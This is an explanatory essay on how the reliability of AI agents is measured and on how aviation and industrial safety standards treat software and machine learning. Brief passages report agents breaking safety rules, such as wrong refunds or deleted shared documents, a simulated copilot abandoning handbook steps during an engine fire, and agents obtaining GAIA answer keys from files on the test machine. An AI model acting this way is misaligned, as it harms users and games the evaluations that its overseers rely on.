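In principle, an anomaly detector could reduce alarm floods by combining many related readings into one alarm. But a plant in an upset differs from normal running in almost every respect, so the detector might also sound continuously just when the operator is busiest. The false alarms at planned shutdowns suggest this could happen. Blakely expects neural networks to do better than classical methods when a plant is changing state, because they can learn more complicated patterns, but he could not test this with his data.

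Another advantage of a limit alarm is that it identifies the reading and the limit it crossed. An engineer can decide in advance how the operator should respond, or leave the response to an automatic shutdown system if a person won't have time to act. An anomaly score may indicate only that something is unusual, and the operator then has to work out what.

A plant that replaced its anomaly detectors with limit alarms would get clearer alarms but lose the chance to catch problems that develop within the limits. It could still have alarm floods, as the Milford Haven refinery did with conventional alarms. Limit alarms are better for hazards that engineers already understand, provided there are few enough for an operator to handle. Anomaly detectors are more useful for finding slower problems, and their alerts can go to an engineer who has time to investigate them instead of to the operator's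 alarm list.

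## Measuring how unpredictably an AI agent fails

Engineers can judge an alarm by how often it misses a hazard and how often it sounds when there isn't one. Developers usually judge an AI agent by its accuracy, the share of test tasks it completes, and often run each task only once. As with the two invoice tools described earlier, accuracy doesn't show whether the failures follow a pattern. Rabanser and colleagues have proposed twelve measures that describe how an agent fails as well as how often.

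### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two AI agents behave like those invoice tools. Both complete 90% of their tasks, but the steady agent always fails the same 10%, while the erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing any task on each attempt.

Running each task several times separates them. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

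where *T* is the number of tasks and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's success rate on task *t*. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent's success rate is either 1 or 0 on every task, so it scores 1. The erratic agent's success rate is 0.9 on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

The difference matters most for tasks that come up repeatedly. If an office picks a task at random and runs it eight times, the steady agent has a 90% chance of succeeding all eight times. The erratic agent's chance is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. But if someone can tell when a result is wrong, rerunning the failed tasks once raises the erratic agent's success rate to 99%, while the steady agent would fail them again.

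An agent that failed every task every time would get an outcome consistency score of 1, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that an agent is good or that anyone knows which tasks it fails. Any deterministic program would score 1 if researchers reset it to the same state before each run, including the autopilot logic that many pilots could not explain. Outcome consistency is useful for comparing AI agents, but it can't show whether people would find a deterministic replacement easier to predict.

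The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would succeed every time on about 59% of tasks and look perfectly consistent on them. Its measured score would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64. The researchers' original formula understated consistency. It gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where they publish their results. Four successes in five scored the same as three in five, while the corrected formula gives 0.36 and 0.04 respectively.

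### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues group their measures under four headings drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The examples here are adapted from their hypothetical ones.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and cost about the same | An agent approves a refund on three runs and refuses the same refund on two |
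| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the request | An agent books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM" |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success | An agent reports 90% confidence in its bug reports, but only 55% of them are right |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | An agent permanently deletes shared documents |

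The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

The robustness score is the agent's accuracy after a change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1. Because the score compares two averages, it can hide the same kind of problem as accuracy does. If rewording the requests makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete, and complete ten it used to fail, its score is still 1.

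### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it completes than on the ones it fails. An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating at all.

Suppose two agents each read 100 forms and get 80 right. The uninformative agent reports 80% confidence on every form. The informative agent reports 95% on 80 forms, of which 76 are right, and 20% on the other 20, of which 4 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. A clerk with time to check 20 forms could check the informative agent's low-confidence forms and catch 16 of its 20 errors. With the uninformative agent, the clerk would have to pick forms at random and catch about 4.

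The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The uninformative agent scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and the informative one scores about 0.88. An overconfident agent can still be useful if it discriminates well, because the clerk can rank its answers by confidence and check the lowest.

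Rabanser and colleagues base their overall predictability score on the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. They square the difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), average the squares over all the tasks and subtract that average from 1. The informative agent gets 0.93, but the uninformative one still gets 0.84. If the uninformative agent became 90% accurate and reported 90% confidence every time, it would get 0.91 without having become any better at identifying its errors. The score therefore depends on accuracy, although the researchers describe their measures as independent of it.

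They also asked the agents for their confidence only after each task. That can help someone decide which results to check, but it comes too late to withhold a task from the agent or stop a refund the agent has already paid.

### Small gains over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, calculation and reading files, and 26 from tau-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that allowed it, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as server load. In further runs, they reworded the tasks, changed data formats and introduced faults into a fifth of the tool calls.

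Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench, where agents choose from a fixed set of tools, and hardly at all on GAIA, where they work on the open web. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Outcomes often differed between runs of the same task. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task. Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the request.

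Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although most agents were still badly overconfident on tau-bench. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Even on tau-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 reported confidence that was modestly useful for deciding which results to accept. The most accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard completed 80% of its tasks but scored only 0.54 for discrimination. Newer models broke fewer safety rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

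The reliability gains look small partly because of the scale. On the leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness and 0.80 for outcome consistency, the latter largely because it fails so regularly. Scores that start this high have little room to rise, so the separate measures are more informative than the total.

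The tests also had faults. Of tau-bench's 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so the researchers used only the other 26. Leaving out the faulty tasks made the agents look more predictable, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right seem overconfident. On GAIA, agents could get the correct answers from a file on the test computer or from copies of the test on the web. The researchers blocked access to both before publishing the final results.

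Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with a single set of supporting software for the agents on each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. They also note that other researchers might choose different measures, and that setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. Engineers normally define reliability in terms of a known pattern of use and an agreed definition of failure, and neither exists yet for agents that do open-ended work.

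### Would more capable models solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. But they argue against relying on better accuracy to make agents reliable, because agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve. In the meantime, two equally accurate agents can need very different supervision.

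In *New Paper*, an essay about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would have to be somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate for its unpredictability not to matter. An agent handling 1,000 requests a day would fail about once a day at 99.9%, and once in 100 days at 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this threshold. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, though they acknowledge that reliability would reach 100% in three years if it kept improving in a straight line.

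For low-stakes work, the objection is stronger than their reply suggests. If the erratic agent's accuracy rose from 90% to 99%, its outcome consistency would rise from 0.64 to 0.96 and its chance of eight successes in a row from 43% to 92%. An office that can easily correct mistakes might be satisfied with that, but it would still be a poor basis for letting the agent delete databases.

### Simulated cockpit emergencies

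*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently language models follow aircraft emergency procedures. Twelve models acted as copilot in 73 simulated emergencies on two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44. Each model operated the switches and levers while an imaginary captain flew. To succeed, it had to meet every goal from the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule. The simulator was deterministic, so differences between runs came from the models.

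The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs. Each model tried every task three times, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded all three times on 53.4% of tasks. That figure would have been about 38% if the model had been equally likely to succeed on every task, and 72.6% if it had always failed the same tasks. Its behaviour was therefore between that of the erratic agent and the steady one.

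The more consistent agent sometimes broke safety rules more often. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max both had a success rate of about 59%. Qwen was more consistent, succeeding all three times on 51% of tasks compared with Gemini's 43%, but it broke a safety rule in almost 10% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Gemini.

In about two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals of the procedure but left something else undone. In nearly all the others, it missed a critical goal. The models were often able to perform the steps they left out. Depending on the model, 44% to 89% of the omitted steps were ones it carried out in another run of the same task.

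Yuan and colleagues also read 557 failed runs from four models that show their reasoning. The most common problem, in 54% of them, was inconsistent execution, such as skipping a step without explanation after doing it in another run. In 39%, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. During an electrical fire on the Cessna, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the standby battery armed because it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". The handbook requires the pilot to switch it off, and because the model didn't, the simulated fire kept burning. The model checked the fire warning repeatedly and wrote that it "might just stay lit until we reset things". It then opened the cabin vents, restored the power and ended the task with the warning still on.

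Several models made some of the same mistakes. Three of the four closed a flap on a burning Piper engine to starve the fire of air, although the handbook calls for the flap to be open. Such reasoning is plausible in general but wrong for the particular aircraft. On the 20 tasks from scenarios with shared mistakes like this, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of runs, compared with 80% on a set of tasks that were about equally hard for the weakest models. Someone who knows the handbook could learn to expect these errors, but a second model might not catch them because it could make the same ones.

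The models had to recall the procedures from memory. A real copilot aid would presumably have a handbook and checklist to consult, so these success rates probably understate what it could do.

### More recent models

Models released since mid-2026 still give mixed results when researchers repeat a task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing an order or updating an insurance claim. Automated checks then compared the company's records with what they should have been.

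Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of individual runs and completed 47.5% of tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, succeeded in 57.4% of individual runs but completed only 17.6% of tasks every time. The two models therefore differed much more in repeated success than in average accuracy. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its results were mixed on more than three-quarters of tasks. Succeeding 20 times in a row is a demanding test, since even an agent with a 99% chance of success on each run would fail at least once about 18% of the time.

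Averages can hide this variation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 tasks and found that average scores barely changed, because improvements on some tasks cancelled out declines on others. But of the 24 tasks that succeeded at least once in five runs, only 12 succeeded every time. The variation was concentrated in certain tasks, and the typical task hardly varied.

Results are similar on difficult programming tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 programming tasks and awarded partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks on all five attempts. The researchers chose tasks that are hard for current models, so the models should do better on everyday programming.

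Some failures are consistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical work. In one of its task categories, 11 of the 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts.

Repeating a task under ideal conditions can also miss failures that appear only in a messier setting. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares agents' performance on clean tasks and on versions of those tasks with realistic hazards. The success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. For all 13 models that had four attempts at each task, more of the drop came from tasks they could no longer complete at all than from tasks they now completed only sometimes. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks but first on those with hazards. Rabanser and colleagues may therefore have found high robustness because their tests were mild. They acknowledge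 that the tests covered only some of the disturbances that agents meet in practice.

### Do AI errors match human expectations?

Most users have neither repeated runs nor a discrimination score, so they have to guess where a tool will fail. They often base the guess on how hard the task would be for a person.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested that approach on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models solved additions and anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and reformatted information. The researchers rated the difficulty of each question using people's estimates of how often a person would fail. On average, the models did worse on questions that people considered harder. But they also failed on some very easy questions. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still get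 3,913 + 92 wrong. There was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking the answers.

Newer models in these families were more accurate, but they gained little on easy questions. GPT-4, for example, improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Models trained to follow instructions were less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. They did not reliably avoid harder questions more often than easier ones, and human checkers often accepted wrong answers. The study did not include models that use tools or the reasoning techniques now common, so its error rates are out of date.

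Later studies have found that human difficulty is still an uneven guide to where models fail. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of earlier research on marking pupils' short answers, language models did not reliably do worse on the questions that human markers disagreed about. The models' errors often had other causes, such as children's spelling.

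A model's rating of how hard a task is does not reliably predict whether the model will fail. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' difficulty ratings agreed more closely with each other than with students' actual results, and that larger models were no better. The models were also close to chance at predicting their own failures. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest had little relation to whether they succeeded. Adding a misleading detail to a question lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, with the largest drops on tasks the models had rated as easier.

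A more promising method measures difficulty on several scales instead of one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used a language model to rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales. These cover the kinds of reasoning and knowledge a question requires, how unusual it is, and how long it is. For example, a list of ten easy sums requires no more mathematical skill than one sum, but it gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

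The researchers then estimated each model's ability on the same scales. A model with a logical reasoning ability of 2 will probably fail a question that needs level 4, however easy the question is in other respects. A program trained on the ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that worked directly from the text, especially for unfamiliar kinds of question. They tested this on 15 models answering questions, but an agent's longer jobs may be harder to rate. Because the prediction is available before the model starts work, a company could use it to send tasks the model would probably fail to a person instead.

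## What testing can show and what safety rules require

Repeating each task 20 times can expose an erratic AI agent, but a tool that passes every test may still fail once people rely on it. What we can conclude from a perfect score depends mainly on the number of trials, and the calculation is the same for a language model as for a deterministic program. But engineers can also read the deterministic program's logic, which gives them evidence they can't get from its outputs. Aviation and industrial regulators built their rules around that evidence, and they are now deciding what evidence to accept for machine learning instead.

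### The 3/n rule

Suppose a tool fails on a fraction *p* of its cases, and an office tries it on *n* cases picked at random. Each case goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A high failure rate would make such a clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

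$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* trials without a failure, the office can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or 99% confident that it is below about 4.6/*n*. To show with 95% confidence that a tool fails on fewer than one case in 1,000, the office needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the tool fails once, the office needs about 4,700 trials in total. If the developer then repairs the fault, strictly speaking, the count should start again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

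*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) sets out the strict conditions under which alone the rule holds. The test cases must have the same mix as the real ones, so testing a tool on 3,000 clean domestic invoices doesn't show how it will handle foreign ones. Each trial must have the same chance of failing whatever happened in earlier trials, so the tool usually has to start each case afresh. Somebody also has to notice every failure. This is easy with a refund amount, but checking a summary of a long contract requires reading the contract.

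Ladkin takes the first condition literally. In some software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, in which the software stops doing its normal job. If that combination never arose at the old site but occasionally arises at the new one, a long record without failures is poor evidence that the software will work at the new site. Hidden dependencies can also mislead assessors. One developer assured assessors that its program did not use GPS, but the program stopped working properly soon after they switched on a GPS jammer.

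The derivation holds whether or not the tool is deterministic, because nobody knows in advance which cases will make even a deterministic program fail. Running such a program 3,000 times on the same invoice, from the same starting state, counts as only one trial because the result cannot vary, so the office needs 3,000 different invoices. Repeated runs of an AI agent on one invoice show how often it fails on that invoice, but they show little about the others.

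### One failure in a billion hours

The same reasoning works for a device that runs continuously. If it runs for *T* hours without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/*T* per hour, with 95% confidence.

For airliners, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even a system that meets this limit would have about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. To show by testing that a system meets the limit, engineers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for 1,000 units running side by side.

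Years of airline service are not enough to show that a system meets the limit on failure rates. The filter that failed on Qantas Flight 72 had caused one known accident in over 28 million flight hours. Even with no accidents, those hours would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one in nine million hours, roughly a hundred times the limit.

Two papers from 1993 made this case for ordinary, deterministic software, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that one unit would run on test for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the average wait to 114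 years. They also examined several ways of shortening the test.

One approach is to remove faults as testing finds them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli took data from six experimental programs and assumed that each program's failure rate would keep falling along the same trend. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

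Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version failed on one input in a million, and failures were independent, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have by chance. To claim the low failure rate that independence would give, engineers would have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

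Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test a system that receives one input a day to this level of reliability in about 16 months. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length would save no time. Checking an answer also often takes longer than computing it, which slows testing further.

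Computers have since become much faster. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the pair's earlier paper, accepts that engineers can now simulate far more testing. The weak points are then the realism of the simulation and the correctness of the program that checks the results. It also says the earlier paper never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the budget. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had to fail on no more than one demand in 10 million, while the proposed design for a later British reactor called for one in a billion.

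These obstacles don't apply to most office work. A company that can tolerate one wrong refund in 1,000 can compare an AI tool with a deterministic one by testing both on the same 3,000 past requests, if it knows the right answers. But testing alone cannot justify using either tool for a function that must fail less than once in a billion hours.

### What explicit logic adds

Engineers who can read a program's logic can check it in ways that do not depend on which cases a test includes.

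Engineers can trace a requirement, such as giving refunds on orders less than thirty days old, to the line of code that implements it and the test that checks it. Tracing from code back to requirements exposes code that nobody asked for, like a forgotten maintenance mode.

They can also measure structural coverage, or how much of the program's logic the tests have exercised. The simplest measure counts the lines that have run. A stricter one, *modified condition/decision coverage*, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, the simplified rule for thrust reversers at Warsaw opened them only if the left and right landing gear legs both carried enough load. Three tests satisfy the stricter measure for this rule. In the first, both legs carry enough load and the reversers open. In the second only the left leg does, in the third only the right, and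 the reversers stay shut in both. With ten conditions, the minimum is usually 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination.

If a program has few enough states, a computer can check all of them, as in the searches for mode confusion. For larger programs, engineers can sometimes write a mathematical proof. For example, a proof might show that a refund program never pays a customer more than the order cost. The proof would cover every possible order, including those no tester would think of, so it can support a claim that no feasible number of tests could.

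But all four methods compare a program with its specification. The reverser logic at Warsaw would have passed the three tests above, because it did what its designers had specified. Littlewood and Strigini add that proofs can contain mistakes, and that a proof applies to a formal description of a product, which may not match the real product. In 1993 they thought proof might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem that qualified. By 2011 they found that the tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

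Only some of this evidence carries over to neural networks:

| Evidence | Explicit program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable requirements | Engineers can link each requirement to particular code and tests | They can link requirements to training data and tests, but not to particular weights |
| Structural coverage | Gaps reveal logic that no test has exercised | One test can run nearly all the code, so full coverage means little |
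| Exhaustive state checking | Feasible when there are few states | Feasible only when there are very few possible inputs |
| Proof | Feasible for small programs, and for some properties of larger ones | Feasible for small networks and narrowly defined properties |

Coverage is a less useful measure for a neural network than for a conventional program. If a refund program runs different code for old and new orders, measuring coverage will show that a test with only new orders missed some of it. A network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input, and the differences in its behaviour come from its weights. Testers can record which artificial neurons a test activates, but a neuron rarely corresponds to a requirement, so a list of inactive neurons does not show what the tests have missed.

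In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues mathematically proved several properties of experimental neural networks for a drone collision-avoidance system. Each network had only five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. A proof for a large language model would require far more computation. The property to prove would also be hard to specify, because "never give a misleading summary" has no mathematical definition, unlike "never advise a turn towards a nearby aircraft".

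The ordinary software that runs a neural network is easier to assure than the network itself. Engineers can check that it does the arithmetic correctly and gets the same result every time, but the network's answers can still be wrong, as they can after the batch-size fix for language models.

### How aviation approves software

Aviation authorities decided decades ago not to ask for a measured failure rate for software. The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. Developers first classify each piece of software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). They must then meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E.

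The objectives require developers to trace requirements down to the code, review the results and test against the requirements, but none sets a failure rate for the software to meet. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level A they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage. Many level A objectives require someone other than the developer to do the checking. A supplement, DO-333, explains how proofs can replace some of the tests.

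The reason, according to a passage Littlewood and Strigini quote from an earlier edition, was that no existing method could estimate the probability of software errors reliably enough to set a numerical limit. They took this to mean that aviation required a very low failure probability but, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted a certification method that fell short of doing so. According to *Design for Validation*, a paper on designing systems so that engineers can check them, Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, conceded that the authority could not fully verify the software of the A320, which it had already certified.

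### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning does not fit DO-178C well, because the standard's central chain of evidence runs from requirements to code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a machine-learning system's function is "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". No engineer can specify pixel by pixel what a runway looks like in fog, so a network that has to recognise one is partly specified by the examples in its training data.

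European regulators have gone furthest towards new rules, though these are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. In June 2026 the agency published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with guidance for companies seeking approval.

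In a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones. For machine learning, it argues, "the behaviour of the model cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Developers would therefore have to show that their data represent the system's operating conditions, and that the model works on unseen data and copes with disturbances. They would also have to monitor it in service. A human in the loop is not enough unless that person has a workable role, with suitable training and a way to override the system.

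The evidence required would depend on how much people rely on the tool's output. For an AI tool used in an approved organisation, EASA suggests that no formal qualification may be necessary if somebody fully and independently verifies the output. If people act on the output unchecked in safety-related work, the tool should qualify at a level that matches the risk. This distinction would also make sense outside aviation, provided that people really check the output, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that they often don't.

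The industry is writing a companion standard, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), whose joint committee has worked on the subject since 2019, describe it as guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025 and aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it among standards under development. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of June 2027 for a separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

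The FAA has a plan but no equivalent proposed rules. Its 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance distinguishes *learned* AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing while in use. The difference matters because a system that keeps learning is no longer quite the one that engineers tested. The roadmap calls for adopting AI gradually, starting where the risks are low, and using industry standards where possible. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a three-year American research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

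### Integrity levels in industrial control

Industrial plants often rely on a safety function, a separate mechanism that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The high-level switch at Buncefield was meant to trigger one. According to ISA (2024), a safety function in a process plant usually has a sensor, some logic and a final element such as a shutdown valve. Engineers analyse the hazards to decide how reliable the safety function must be.

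IEC 61508, the standard that distinguishes random from systematic failures, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each sets a limit on how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The limit is per demand for a function that acts only occasionally, and per hour for one that works continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, used the 3/*n* rule to work out how much clean operation would demonstrate each level with 95% confidence:

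| Level | Failure limit per demand | Clean demands needed | Failure limit per hour | Clean hours needed | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

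Testing could plausibly demonstrate any of the levels for a function that acts on demand, if engineers can simulate the demands realistically. For a function that operates continuously, testing quickly becomes impractical unless many identical units are in service.

The standard does not require such a demonstration for software. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that it attaches a numerical target to a safety function's level but recommends development methods for the software inside that function. They argue that the software inherits the target and that its developers should routinely show they have met it. They knew of very few cases where anyone had shown this to an assessor's satisfaction.

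### What the industrial rules say about AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little about AI. Its part on software includes a table of design techniques, one of which is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The table makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer can still use such a technique at those levels by justifying it in the safety plan and agreeing it with the assessor. The entry covers only AI that corrects faults. A neural network that performed the safety function itself would face a bigger obstacle in the rest of the standard, which calls for specifications and designs that people can review.

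A third edition of the standard would deal with AI directly. It was due in late 2026 or early 2027, according to *Desirable properties of software*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices. The draft text, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, divides software algorithms into three technology classes. The standard would apply to class I as it stands, and to class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not extend the standard to class III algorithms, although developers could still apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs them.

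*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), an ISO/IEC technical report better known as TR 5469, defines the classes. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. For class II, existing standards are not enough, but suitable methods can fill the gaps. For class III, nobody has yet identified such methods. A small network with a narrow job might fall into class II, while a large language model making safety decisions would probably be in class III.

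TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: working inside a safety function, controlling equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and helping engineers design a safety function. It is a technical report, so it provides information rather than requirements. TS 22440 builds on it and would supply the requirements that the new edition of IEC 61508 needs for class II.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK issued blunter guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough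 to make critical decisions by itself and can give operators plausible but false information.

They do not recommend removing AI from plants altogether. Their examples of its use include predicting when a generator will need maintenance, but they advise companies to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. A company that uses AI should set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant switches to a non-AI system, and make sure that conventional automation or manual control can take over. It should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events, especially when hazards are rare.

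CISA and its partners acknowledge that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that it is unclear whether current methods of explaining an AI system's decisions are good enough for industrial plants. Their guidance is voluntary, and its advice on safety decisions is based on the agencies' judgement, not on measured failure rates for language models or the systems that would replace them.

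### Does a good process show that software is safe?

DO-178C and IEC 61508 are both based on the assumption that careful development produces dependable software. Critics object that following a process does not demonstrate a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for what a company can infer from its past success with a development method. If the company started with no opinion about the method, and all ten products it built that way were comparable and reliable enough, it should put the chance of success on the next comparable product at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That leaves an 8% chance of missing the target, which is a lot for a flight control system. In practice the company may not know that the first ten succeeded, because they would need to run for a very long time to prove it.

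Littlewood and Strigini think that anyone who claims one set of practices is better than another is making a claim about how often the resulting systems will fail, and that this claim should be open to evidence. They do not accept the standard reply that authorities are right to rely on good practice because it is impossible to prove a rate of one failure in a billion hours. They also disagree with engineers who reject probabilities for design faults altogether because they think the numbers encourage self-deception.

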